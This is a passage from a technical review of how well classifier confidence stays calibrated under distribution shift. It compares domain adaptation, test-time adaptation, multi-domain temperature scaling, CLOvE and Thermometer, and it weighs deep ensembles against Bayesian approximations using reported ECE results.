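3. Train the real network on true source labels and on both hard and adjusted soft target labels.

Better temperatures should give better soft labels, and therefore a better copy. To justify this, Li and colleagues argue that perfectly calibrated soft labels are equivalent, on average, to hard ones. That holds if each hard label is drawn at random according to the true probabilities, but self-training always takes the most likely class. For a pixel with a 70% chance of being road, soft labels teach the network to report 70%, while the hard label teaches it to report 100%. The theory therefore doesn't explain why the method should calibrate the network, so the evidence that it does has to come from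 the experiments.

Those experiments covered street scenes and microscope images. For a shift from images of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* to real German streets, ECE with the strongest adaptation method tested was 10.4% without calibration, 7.9% with a source-fitted temperature, 6.0% with PseudoCal and 4.6% with DA-Cal. For a shift from clear to bad weather, the corresponding values were 18.9%, 15.7%, 14.6% and 10.6%. On electron microscope images of brain tissue from a different species, DA-Cal reduced ECE from 21.7% to 5.2%, compared with 10.9% for PseudoCal and 8.7% for an ensemble of three networks. Segmentation accuracy also improved by about one to two points.

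The "oracle" in this study is a network trained on target labels, without further calibration. DA-Cal's ECE on the German streets was lower than the oracle's (4.6% against 5.9%), but that doesn't mean DA-Cal beat the best possible temperature.

PseudoCal's rank for segmentation also varies between papers. Hu and colleagues tested it on networks trained only on the video game images. Its ECE on real streets was 5.7%, worse than a source-fitted temperature (4.6%) or an ensemble (2.7%). Li and colleagues tested it on adapted networks, where it beat both. They also averaged ECE over classes, so rare classes such as bicycles counted as much as road, whereas Hu and colleagues weighted all pixels equally. The difference in networks or in averaging could have changed the ranking.

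### Adapting while the classifier is in use

All the methods so far collect target images before anyone relies on the predictions. Test-time adaptation instead updates the classifier as new cases arrive. Its best-known method, Tent, adjusts only the layers that normalise a network's internal signals. It does so by minimising the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

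Entropy is lowest when the network gives one class a probability of 1, whether or not that class is correct. In the scanner example, the classifier has a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.68 at the new hospital. Raising confidence to 0.95 without changing any prediction lowers entropy from 0.50 to 0.20, an improvement by this measure. But it also widens the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.12 to 0.27 and raises log loss, which uses the labels, from 0.67 to 0.99.

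*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that adapting with Tent tripled the calibration error on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. The error kept rising during the updates even though the type of noise stayed the same, so adapting to more unlabelled images of this kind would have made calibration worse.

Adaptation can also leave a network underconfident. *MIRA* (2026) tested Tent on ImageNet photographs with artificial fog. A ResNet-34 became overconfident, but an EfficientNet-B0 remained underconfident, and the gap between confidence and accuracy didn't close for either network as adaptation went on. A rule that always lowers confidence would have helped the ResNet-34 but made the EfficientNet-B0 more underconfident. *MIRA* instead makes small random changes to the classifier and gives more influence to predictions that those changes don't alter, which narrowed the gap for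 both networks.

Similar problems arise in vision-language models, which classify images by comparing them with written class names. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) examines images for which adaptation leaves the predicted class unchanged. Accuracy on these images can't have improved, so a rise in confidence is justified only if the model was underconfident before. The paper therefore uses the original model's uncertainty as a reference and relates the loss of calibration to how far adaptation lowers entropy below that level.

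Other researchers replace the objective. One common procedure adjusts the text prompt for each image by averaging the model's predictions over several altered versions of the image, then minimising the entropy of that average. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) compares the average *q* with the prediction *p* for the original image and minimises

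$$-\sum_k q_k\ln p_k-H(q)$$

This is zero whenever *p* and *q* agree, even if both are uncertain, so the model isn't rewarded for being more confident than the altered images warrant. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) doesn't use entropy. It adapts the network so that target inputs score as less unusual, and the score doesn't directly reward confidence in the leading class. In its experiments, calibration error fell during adaptation.

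According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), many safeguards address the danger that the network assigns every input to the same class, rather than miscalibration. SHOT, for example, makes individual predictions more certain while keeping the predicted classes varied across a batch, which doesn't ensure calibration. Hu and colleagues tested a network that SHOT had adapted from ImageNet photographs to sketches, and found an accuracy of 34.3% and an ECE of 34.7%. PseudoCal reduced the ECE to 8.4% using about 50,000 unlabelled sketches, but Hu and colleagues warn that it may struggle with a small batch or a single image, which is often all a deployed classifier receives at a time.

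Calibration has received even less attention in object detection, where a network must also locate each object. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection across domains, finds no standard method that adapts a detector for both accuracy and calibration. Many adaptation methods use the detector's confidence to select which of its own predictions to train it on, so poor calibration can also undermine the adaptation.

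## Experiments with several labelled training domains

To test a classifier on a domain that supplied no data, researchers train and calibrate it on all but one of the labelled domains, then test it on the remaining one. They usually repeat this with each domain in turn. This tests the classifier on an unseen shift, but the held-out domain often differs from the training domains in much the same way as they differ from each other.

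Good calibration on the training domains gives little assurance of good calibration on a new domain. Dong and colleagues calibrated a network on the art, cartoons and sketches in PACS. Its ECE was 3.8% on those domains and 22.3% on the photographs.

A developer must also choose between trained networks without labels from the new domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared several ways to make this choice. When networks were chosen by their accuracy in the training domains, ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy on PACS, about a point more than invariant risk minimisation, which was designed for shifts between domains.

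### Three uses of calibration across domains

Wald and colleagues, whose theorems link calibration in every training domain to stable features, also propose three practical methods. The simplest is a model selection method that recalibrates every candidate, measures its ECE in each training domain and averages the results. It then picks the candidate with the lowest average ECE among those whose accuracy in the training domains exceeds a user-set threshold.

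The second method, robust isotonic regression, adjusts an existing classifier. Ordinary isotonic regression on pooled data can leave each domain miscalibrated, so the robust version looks for the non-decreasing function *z* with the lowest squared error in the worst domain:

$$\min_z\;\max_e\;\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\bigl(z(f_{e,i})-y_{e,i}\bigr)^2$$

Here *f<sub>e,i</sub>* is the score of example *i* in domain *e*, *y<sub>e,i</sub>* is its label and *n<sub>e</sub>* is the number of examples in the domain. The aim is to limit the worst miscalibration, but squared error also depends on how unpredictable the outcomes are. Take the two hospitals from the earlier example, where 85% and 95% of patients with a score of 0.9 are ill, and suppose every patient has that score. A probability of 0.90 would be off by 0.05 at both hospitals. The robust method instead gives 0.85, which is off by 0.10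 at the second hospital, because outcomes at the first are harder to predict and the squared error there is larger at any probability above 0.5.

The third method, CLOvE, adds a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss. Let *r<sub>i</sub>* be the classifier's confidence on example *i*, and let *c<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. With *m<sub>e</sub>* examples from domain *e*, the penalty is

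$$\sum_e\frac{1}{m_e^2}\sum_{i,j\in e}(c_i-r_i)(c_j-r_j)\,k(r_i,r_j),\qquad k(r_i,r_j)=e^{-2.5(r_i-r_j)^2}$$

The inner sum is a calibration penalty that Kumar and co-authors proposed earlier for a single domain. If all predictions have the same confidence, the kernel *k* is 1 and the penalty is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The scanner classifier, with a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.68, would have a penalty of 0.12², or 0.0144.

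Errors in opposite directions largely cancel, but not completely, because the kernel gives less weight to pairs with very different confidence. Suppose half the predictions have a confidence of 0.6 and half 0.9, and both are too high by 0.1. The penalty is then about 0.009. If the 0.9 predictions are too low by 0.1 instead, the penalty drops to 0.001, although the ECE is still 0.1. In practice, CLOvE therefore penalizes consistent overconfidence much more heavily than errors that offset each other.

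### What the tests of CLOvE measured

Wald and colleagues trained 100 networks on Colored MNIST with each of three methods: ordinary training, IRMv1 and CLOvE. Average ECE in the training domains predicted accuracy in the shifted test domain better than the IRMv1 penalty did, with a correlation of −0.92 compared with −0.59.

Selecting a network by ECE still depended on the accuracy threshold. One test used the domains from the earlier shape and colour example, where colour predicts the label correctly only 10% of the time in the test domain. The network with the best accuracy in the training domains scored 85% in those domains and 11% in the test domain. Selection by ECE found a network with 65% test accuracy, but only when the threshold was below 75%. Test accuracy fell sharply above that value, which is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only shape. A real developer wouldn't know this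 value.

The main tests used larger datasets from WILDS, a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours at a hospital left out of training. CivilComments contains online comments, and the task is to recognise toxic comments regardless of which demographic group they mention. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks that started from ordinary training.

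| Method | FMoW, worst region | Camelyon17, new hospital | CivilComments, average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 32.6 | 66.7 | 63.7 |
| Isotonic regression on pooled data | 33.1 | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| Robust isotonic regression | 37.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| CLOvE | 44.2 | 75.8 | 80.4 |

Isotonic regression can change accuracy because it can move a score across the decision threshold. For example, mapping 0.45 to 0.55 changes the prediction from negative to positive.

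All these figures are accuracies. Wald and colleagues report ECE only for the training domains, even in their appendix. The appendix's only measure of probabilities under shift is log loss on Colored MNIST. The WILDS results therefore don't show that CLOvE keeps confidence calibrated in a new domain.

It is also unclear how much of the accuracy gain comes from the penalty. CLOvE trained a small new network on the original network's features, using labelled validation data that the original network wasn't trained on. For FMoW, the original network was trained on images from 2002–2013, the new one was trained on nearly 20,000 images from 2013–2016, and the test images came from 2016–2018. The main comparison doesn't include a network retrained on the same validation data without the penalty. On Camelyon17, accuracy rose by 9 points, but the original network's accuracy had a standard deviation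 of 14.4 points over four runs.

The datasets also differ in how new their test domains are. In CivilComments, the training set includes comments about every group in the test set. Wald and colleagues call the FMoW regions unseen, but their appendix describes a split by year, with the same five regions as subgroups. Camelyon17 is the clearest test of a new domain.

### Selecting by calibration, with calibration measured

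Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, tested a similar selection rule and did measure calibration in the new domain. They saved 51 versions of the network in each of 540 training runs. Their rule keeps the versions whose accuracy in the training domains is within half a percentage point of the best. It then picks the one with the best combination of log loss and class-wise calibration error in those domains.

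They used PACS to choose the accuracy limit and the two measures, then tested the rule in 360 runs on Office-Home and TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations. On average, calibration in the new domain was slightly better than when choosing by accuracy alone. The average squared gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.028 to 0.025 on Office-Home and from 0.091 to 0.089 on TerraIncognita. The typical gap therefore fell from about 17 to 16 percentage points on Office-Home and stayed at about 30 on TerraIncognita. Average accuracy in the new domain hardly changed, but accuracy fell by at least one point in 14% of all 540 runs.

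The accuracy limit was essential. When Liu and colleagues dropped it on Office-Home and chose the version with the lowest ECE, they selected the one saved before training in 94% of runs. Average accuracy in the new domain was 2.6%, close to chance for 65 classes.

### Reserving whole domains for calibration

In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) calibrate on domains that were not used for training, because even held-out images from a training domain have a style the network has already seen. On Office-Home, they trained on one style, calibrated on two others and tested on the fourth. On DomainNet, they trained on two styles, calibrated on three and tested on the sixth.

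They compared three ways of using the calibration domains. The first fits a single temperature to all the domains. The second sorts the images into eight or nine clusters by their features, fits a temperature to each cluster and gives every new image the temperature of the nearest cluster. The third fits a linear regression that predicts a cluster's temperature from its average features, then applies it to each new image. The table shows average ECE in percent.

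| Calibration | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 17.0 |
| Temperature fitted on training domains | 10.5 | 16.9 |
| One temperature for all calibration domains | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Temperature of the nearest cluster | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Temperature predicted by regression | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| Temperature fitted on target labels | 3.9 | 2.0 |

A single temperature did about as well as the more elaborate methods, so most of the improvement came simply from using unfamiliar domains. Results were worst for styles at either end of the range from simple drawings to photographs, where fewer of the calibration domains were similar. For a network trained on infographics and paintings, a temperature fitted on those training domains gave an ECE of 7.3% on photographs, while one fitted on clip art, sketches and quick drawings gave 19.8%. The drawings were probably harder for the network than the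 photographs, so the temperature fitted on them was too high.

Reserving domains for calibration also lowers accuracy. When Gong and colleagues used three Office-Home styles for both training and calibration, average accuracy was 63%, compared with 52% when they trained on one style. Using the three styles for both gave an average ECE of 7.0%, almost the same as with reserved domains. Reserving domains reduced ECE substantially only on clip art, from 16% to 10–12%.

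### Multi-domain temperature scaling

Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, predict a temperature for each input with a simpler procedure:

1. Fit a temperature *T<sub>k</sub>* to the labelled calibration data of each domain *k*.
2. Run the network on these inputs and record the features *φ(x)* from its second-to-last layer. Label each input with its domain's temperature.
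3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the features, by minimising $\sum_k\sum_i\bigl(\theta^\top\phi(x_{k,i})-T_k\bigr)^2$.
4. For a new input *x*, divide the scores by the predicted temperature $\theta^\top\phi(x)$.

In the scanner example, suppose one training hospital has only old scanners and another only new ones. Their temperatures are 2.24 and 0.47. If the features show the scanner type, the regression can give each scan the right temperature, and the classifier will be calibrated at a hospital with any mix of the two.

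The method works less well if each training hospital has a mix of old and new scanners. With 10% new scanners at one hospital and 90% at another, the hospitals' temperatures are 1.84 and 0.57. Every scan is labelled with its hospital's temperature, so scans from old scanners end up with a temperature of about 1.71 and those from new scanners with 0.70. Confidence is then 0.69 for old scanners, where accuracy is 0.65, and 0.88 for new ones, where accuracy is 0.95. This is still a clear improvement on a confidence of 0.8 for every scan.

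The experiments covered three datasets. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from different laboratory experiments, and GLDv2 contains photographs of landmarks, divided among hundreds of users. The table gives the range of average ECE (in percent) across three or four networks on domains not used in calibration.

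| Calibration | ImageNet-C | RxRx1 | GLDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1–6.9 | 20.7–26.2 | 11.0–13.9 |
| One temperature for all calibration domains | 4.0–6.5 | 11.8–13.8 | 9.7–10.8 |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | 3.9–4.6 | 5.1–5.4 | 9.0–9.8 |

The method was better than a single temperature for every network, but the difference was large only on RxRx1, where Yu and colleagues calibrated on four experiments and tested on 14 others. The ImageNet-C test was relatively easy because the new domains were the three corruption levels between the mildest and the most severe, and calibration used both of those as well as clean images.

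Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the training domains resemble the new one. They prove an upper bound on the error in a new domain. The bound includes the average error in the training domains and half the distance between the new domain's inputs and a suitable mixture of the training inputs. If the new domain is far from every such mixture, the bound is too loose to be useful.

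A linear regression can also predict unsuitable temperatures for unfamiliar features. A similar regression by Gong and colleagues sometimes did so on DomainNet. For a network trained on sketches and photographs, the regression raised ECE on infographics from 19.4% to 27.6%, while a single temperature fitted on the same calibration domains lowered it to 4.0%.

### Retests with three domains

In *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) retested both methods and proposed a new one. They trained and calibrated on separate images from the same three domains and tested on the fourth. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Digits-DG combines four sets of digits. The table shows average ECE in percent.

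| Calibration | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Digits-DG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 16.9 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| One temperature for all training domains | 9.1 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| Temperature of the nearest cluster | 8.8 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | 9.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| One temperature for perturbed training images | 9.2 | 15.1 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Consistency-guided temperature scaling | 4.3 | 12.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
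| Temperature fitted on target labels | 3.6 | 8.7 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

The clustering method and multi-domain temperature scaling had almost no advantage over a single temperature here. Two differences from the original experiments may explain this. The network had been trained on the calibration domains, so their temperatures didn't reflect its overconfidence on unfamiliar styles. There were also only three domains, so the regression was fitted to just three different temperatures. On Office-Home and Digits-DG, fitting one temperature to artificially perturbed images worked much better, and it doesn't require several domains.

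Consistency-guided temperature scaling creates unfamiliar styles by mixing the domains. It treats the mean and spread of each channel in an early layer of the network as the image's style, and the rest as its content. It then swaps the styles of two images of the same class. The method fits a single temperature that minimises the ordinary log loss plus a penalty for the difference between the prediction for the first image and the predictions for the two mixed versions.

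It had the lowest average ECE on all four datasets, but it raised ECE on domains that were already easy, from 1.3% to 8.6% on PACS photographs and from 2.3% to 11.3% on the Caltech images in VLCS. Choi and colleagues attribute the increase on PACS to their network having been pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The method in effect assumes that the new domain will be harder than the training domains, and it makes a network underconfident when the new domain is easier. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, ECE on the same photographs was 22.3%, so a developer can't tell from the style alone whether a domain will be easy.

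### Learning from many tasks

Research on language models can use many more labelled domains, because each subject of an exam benchmark can serve as one. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network to predict a temperature from a language model's internal representation of a question. The network learns directly from the labelled tasks, by making the correct answers as likely as possible at the temperatures it predicts. For a new task, the method averages the predicted temperatures over the task's unlabelled questions.

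Thermometer was trained on 56 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested on the remaining one. For LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, a small model from 2023, average expected calibration error (ECE) was 26.0% without calibration, 11.9% with one temperature for all training subjects and 7.8% with Thermometer. A temperature fitted to the new subject's labels gave 6.2%. With fewer than about 30 labelled questions from the new subject, Thermometer did better than a temperature fitted to those questions.

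Calibration improved sharply when Shen and colleagues raised the number of subjects used as training tasks from five to ten, and more slowly after that. Even five is more than the three domains in the image retests. The new task isn't entirely unseen, since the method uses its questions, but calibration was only slightly worse when the method predicted a separate temperature for each question.

The MMLU subjects also share one format, with four possible answers to each question. On 23 more varied tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of language tasks, Thermometer was not clearly better than a single temperature for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B. For FLAN-T5-XL, Thermometer had the lower ECE on 20 of the 23 tasks.

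## Comparisons of ensembles and Bayesian approximations

A developer with one labelled source and no knowledge of the target can still train several networks instead of one. In a deep ensemble, each network starts from different random weights and trains separately on the same data, and the ensemble averages their predicted probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and co-authors proposed the method in 2017. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still describes it as the de facto gold standard for estimating a network's uncertainty.

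Averaging could help under shift because training forces the networks to agree only on familiar inputs. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a scan shows a tumour. On a familiar scan, all five give 0.95, so the average is also 0.95. On a scan unlike any in the training data, three give 0.95 and two give 0.05, so the average is (3 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05)/5 = 0.59. If 60% of such scans do show a tumour, the ensemble's estimate is nearly correct, whereas each network is 95% confident in its answer even though three of them are right only 60% of the time and the other two only 40%. Using a single temperature to reduce this overconfidence would also lower confidence on the familiar scans.

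The benefit of an ensemble depends on disagreement among its members, so it can't correct mistakes they share. Five classifiers that all made the same predictions as the one in the scanner example would still have an average confidence of 0.8 at the new hospital, where accuracy is 0.68. Similarly, networks trained on the coloured digits would probably all rely on colour, a spurious feature, and would still agree with one another when the colours are reversed.

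### Averaging over plausible weights

Bayesian methods also average over networks, but they derive the average from probability theory. They start with a prior distribution over the network's weights *w*. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data *D* to give a posterior distribution, in which weights that fit the data well are more probable. The prediction for an input *x* averages over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability:

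$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

Ordinary training keeps only one setting of the weights, roughly the most probable one. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, so practical methods approximate it. The comparisons below cover four of them:

- Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units, as many networks do during training, but continues to do so when making predictions. It runs each input through the network several times and averages the results.
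- Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a separate bell curve for each weight, and adjusts those curves to match the posterior as closely as possible. It then averages the predictions of networks drawn from this distribution.
- The Laplace approximation takes an ordinarily trained network and fits a bell curve to the posterior around its weights, based on how sharply the posterior falls away there. To save computation, people often apply it only to the last layer.
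- SWAG saves the network's weights at intervals during training and fits a bell-shaped distribution to the saved copies. It then draws new networks from that distribution and averages their predictions.

All four explore the neighbourhood of a single trained network, whereas the members of an ensemble can end up far apart. The two ideas can also be combined, for example by training five networks with SWAG and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times the computation and storage of one, while dropout with ten runs takes ten times the computation at prediction time but requires storing only one network.

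### Corrupted images, text and ad clicks

Ovadia and colleagues ran the comparison that later studies build on. They trained each method on ordinary data and tested it on increasingly shifted data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each, giving 80 shifted versions of each test set. They also used 37 million records of whether someone clicked on an online advertisement, which they shifted by randomly replacing the values of categorical features. The probability of replacement set the strength of the shift. Their ensembles had ten members.

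The table gives the upper quartile of ECE over the shifted test sets, so a quarter of the sets had a higher ECE.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.288 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
| Temperature fitted on source | 0.180 | 0.129 | 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Variational inference | 0.187 | – | 0.254 |
| Ensemble | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.141 |

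On the images, the ensemble improved relative to temperature scaling as the shift grew. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling was slightly better at the lower quartile (0.022 against 0.031), but the ensemble was better at the median (0.037 against 0.049). The difference became large only on the hardest corruptions, where the ensemble was still far from calibrated on CIFAR-10.

Doubling the number of filters in a single network was no substitute for an ensemble, as it improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong corruption. Adding networks to the ensemble, up to 50, kept improving the results, but five networks gave most of the gain. Randomising only part of a network helped little on CIFAR-10, where dropout before the last layer left the upper-quartile ECE at 0.292.

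The ad-click results show that findings on images may not generalise. Temperature scaling was worse than no correction. This can happen when a network is slightly underconfident on the source data, so the fitted temperature raises its confidence, and the shift then makes it overconfident. The ensemble did not improve ECE either, although its median Brier score was better than the single network's (0.366 against 0.385). The reliability part of its Brier score was also better than the other methods' at most shift strengths. Reliability squares the calibration gaps, so an ensemble that removes a few large gaps and leaves many small ones does better on that measure than on ECE. Dropout had the lowest upper-quartile ECE, and its Brier score was better than the ensemble's once more than 60% of the feature values were random.

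Variational inference performed least consistently. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or moved them sideways, it had the best Brier score under strong shift, despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. But it was hard to train on larger problems and failed on the ad-click data.

In their text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained a network to sort messages from ten internet newsgroups and then gave it messages from ten others. No answer could be right, so they could check only whether the network became less certain, not whether it was calibrated. Ensembles were the only method that was consistently less certain on the new messages.

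### Why averaging can make calibration worse

Ensembles improved the image results because the single networks were overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, show that averaging lowers confidence whether or not it was too high. For a problem with two classes, let *p* be the predicted probability of the positive class and *Y* the label (1 or 0). They measure overconfidence by

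$$\mathrm{DC}(p)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-p)^2-p(1-p)\bigr]$$

The first term is the actual squared error, and the second is the squared error one would expect if the probabilities were correct. DC is therefore zero for a calibrated classifier. It is positive when a classifier is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. For the average $\bar p$ of *K* classifiers,

$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \mathrm{DC}(p_i)-\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i-p_j)^2\bigr]$$

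The last term measures disagreement and can only lower the result. On the unfamiliar scans in the five-network example, the members' average DC is 0.387 and the disagreement term is 0.389. The two nearly cancel, which is why the ensemble's 0.59 was almost right.

If the members are already calibrated, their average DC is zero and any disagreement makes the ensemble underconfident, even though its predictions may be better than theirs. Suppose half of all patients are ill, and each of two classifiers uses a different medical test. Each test is positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, independently of the other test within each group. Each classifier reports a 0.8 probability of illness after a positive test and 0.2 after a negative one, so it is perfectly calibrated. When both report 0.8, their average is 0.8, but 94% of these patients are ill, because two positive tests are stronger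 evidence than one. The average is therefore worse calibrated than either classifier, with an ECE of about 0.10, but its squared error is lower, 0.13 instead of 0.16, because it separates patients on whom the tests agree from those on whom they don't.

Rahaman and Thiery found the same pattern in networks trained on all of CIFAR-100. Averaging their predictions lowered ECE from 9.8% to 5.9%. When each network was first calibrated with its own temperature, averaging raised ECE from 2.1% to 13.2%. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 78.4% in both cases.

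Shift doesn't always reverse this effect. In another experiment, Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to leave networks underconfident. On images with added noise, the single networks had an ECE of 6.6% and the ensemble 15.1%, although the ensemble was more accurate and had a better Brier score. Fitting a temperature on unshifted images after the averaging reduced the ensemble's ECE to 1.7%. With mixup, averaging over networks drawn by SWAG or dropout also gave a higher ECE than the individual networks had.

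These results don't contradict those of Ovadia and colleagues, whose networks were overconfident to begin with. But they imply that comparisons of ensembles with uncalibrated single networks, or with networks trained by older recipes, exaggerate the benefit of averaging. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* also notes that ensembles have less of an advantage once their members are calibrated, and Roschewitz and colleagues describe the evidence on this question as contradictory.

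### Natural shifts

Seligmann and colleagues moved the comparison from artificial corruptions to six WILDS datasets. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on five of them. Three of the five contain images of wildlife (iWildCam), land use (FMoW) and cells (RxRx1), and the other two contain text from online comments (CivilComments) and product reviews (Amazon). Ensembles had four or five members.

The table shows ECE in percent on the target data. The CivilComments column covers the demographic group on which each classifier was least accurate. Laplace and variational inference were applied only to the last layer.

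| Method | iWildCam | FMoW | RxRx1 | CivilComments | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 14.0 | 35.3 | 26.2 | 35.3 | 6.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 13.8 | 34.9 | 28.8 | 41.7 | 2.0 |
| SWAG | 11.7 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 19.7 | 3.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 5.3 | 44.9 | 9.9 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| Variational inference | 9.7 | 29.3 | 4.5 | 36.2 | 15.4 |
| Ensemble | 1.9 | 12.8 | 7.1 | 34.9 | 5.8 |

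On all three image datasets, the ensemble reduced ECE by more than 60%, partly because its predictions were more accurate. On iWildCam, accuracy rose from 71% to 75%, while average confidence fell from about 85% to 77%. Variational inference and Laplace had low calibration errors on RxRx1, a very hard dataset with 1,139 classes, but these are less impressive given that their accuracies were only 3.8% and 1.0%. The single network reached 8.3% and the ensemble 12.2%.

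The sixth dataset, PovertyMap, requires predicting an area's wealth from satellite images, so calibration there means that intervals contain the true value as often as stated. A single network's intervals missed the stated frequency by 38 percentage points on average. The ensemble reduced this error to 28 points, which is still large.

Seligmann and colleagues left the Camelyon17 tissue images out of the main comparison because much of the accuracy loss there came from batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages recorded during training. When they computed these averages from each batch of test images instead, the gap between source and target accuracy disappeared. A result on this dataset may therefore reflect the normalisation more than the method being tested.

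Averaging also made some networks underconfident, as Rahaman and Thiery's formula predicts. This is clearest in the experiments on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The table gives signed ECE in percent (negative means overconfident).

| Method | No corruption | Strength 1 | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −4.5 | −8.0 | −12.8 | −21.7 |
| Ensemble | +0.3 | −0.3 | −2.7 | −7.5 |
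| Monte Carlo dropout | +0.7 | −0.4 | −4.7 | −14.1 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | +3.1 | +2.6 | 0.0 | −6.9 |
| SWAG | +4.2 | +4.7 | +3.1 | −1.2 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | +9.9 | +11.7 | +11.7 | +8.2 |

SWAG looks best calibrated at the highest corruption strength, but it was underconfident on clean images, and corruption made it more confident relative to its accuracy. A stronger shift would presumably make it overconfident. Combining several SWAG networks made calibration worse at every strength. The ordinary ensemble was nearly perfectly calibrated under weak corruption and clearly overconfident under strong corruption, so even where averaging works well, confidence doesn't fall as fast as accuracy.

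Ensembling can also turn overconfidence into underconfidence under natural shifts. On iWildCam, a single network with the Laplace approximation was overconfident by about 5 percentage points, and an ensemble of such networks was underconfident by nearly as much.

### Why ensembles failed on text

On the two text datasets, the ensemble was hardly more accurate or better calibrated than a single network. Seligmann and colleagues suspect this is largely due to fine-tuning. All members start from almost the same pretrained weights, so they probably arrive at nearly the same solution. The disagreement term in Rahaman and Thiery's formula is then close to zero, so averaging changes little.

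This can't be the whole explanation, because ensembles of image networks worked well even though they also started from shared pretrained weights, with only the last layer set at random. The text training was also nearly as long, with 84,000 updates on CivilComments compared with 97,000 on iWildCam. Seligmann and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the task and the type of network rather than to the training procedure. Both text experiments used DistilBERT, a small language model, and they acknowledge that the problem may be specific to it.

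The other methods weren't dependable alternatives. On CivilComments, SWAG reduced the ECE in the worst group from 35.3% to 19.7% but raised it over all comments from 1.2% to 15.2%. It made the classifier underconfident by lowering confidence in general, not only where the classifier was wrong. Variational inference raised accuracy in the worst group from 42% to 54% but didn't improve calibration there, and it more than doubled the calibration error on Amazon. Dropout had the lowest error on Amazon and the highest on CivilComments.

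### When a more exact average does worse

A closer approximation to the Bayesian average can be much less accurate than an ordinary network under distribution shift. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) approximates the average closely because it draws weights from the posterior itself instead of from a simpler substitute, but it is so slow that even small networks take hours on eight processors. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why HMC can do badly on shifted data. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average was about 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

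Their simplest example uses pixels that never vary. In MNIST, the pixels near the border are black, or zero, in every training image. The network multiplies them by their weights and always gets zero, so the training data carry no information about those weights. Three things follow:

1. The posterior of these weights is the same as their prior, so each network that HMC draws has random values there.
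2. If fog or noise brightens the border of a test image, the network multiplies the new brightness by these random weights and passes the result on to later layers.
3. Ordinary training also penalises large weights, which pushes the unused ones to zero. The brightened border then has no effect.

Suppose there are 100 such pixels and fog raises each from 0 to 1. If the prior gives every weight a standard deviation of 0.1, the fog adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1 to each unit in the first layer. This amount differs between sampled networks, so they disagree on the foggy image because of arbitrary values, not because they interpret the digit differently.

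Izmailov and colleagues prove that the problem extends to any weighted sum of pixels that is constant throughout the training data. They expected noise to do the most damage because it breaks these regularities, while rotating or enlarging an image mostly preserves them. Their experimental results matched this prediction. On foggy digits, one of the Bayesian networks did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

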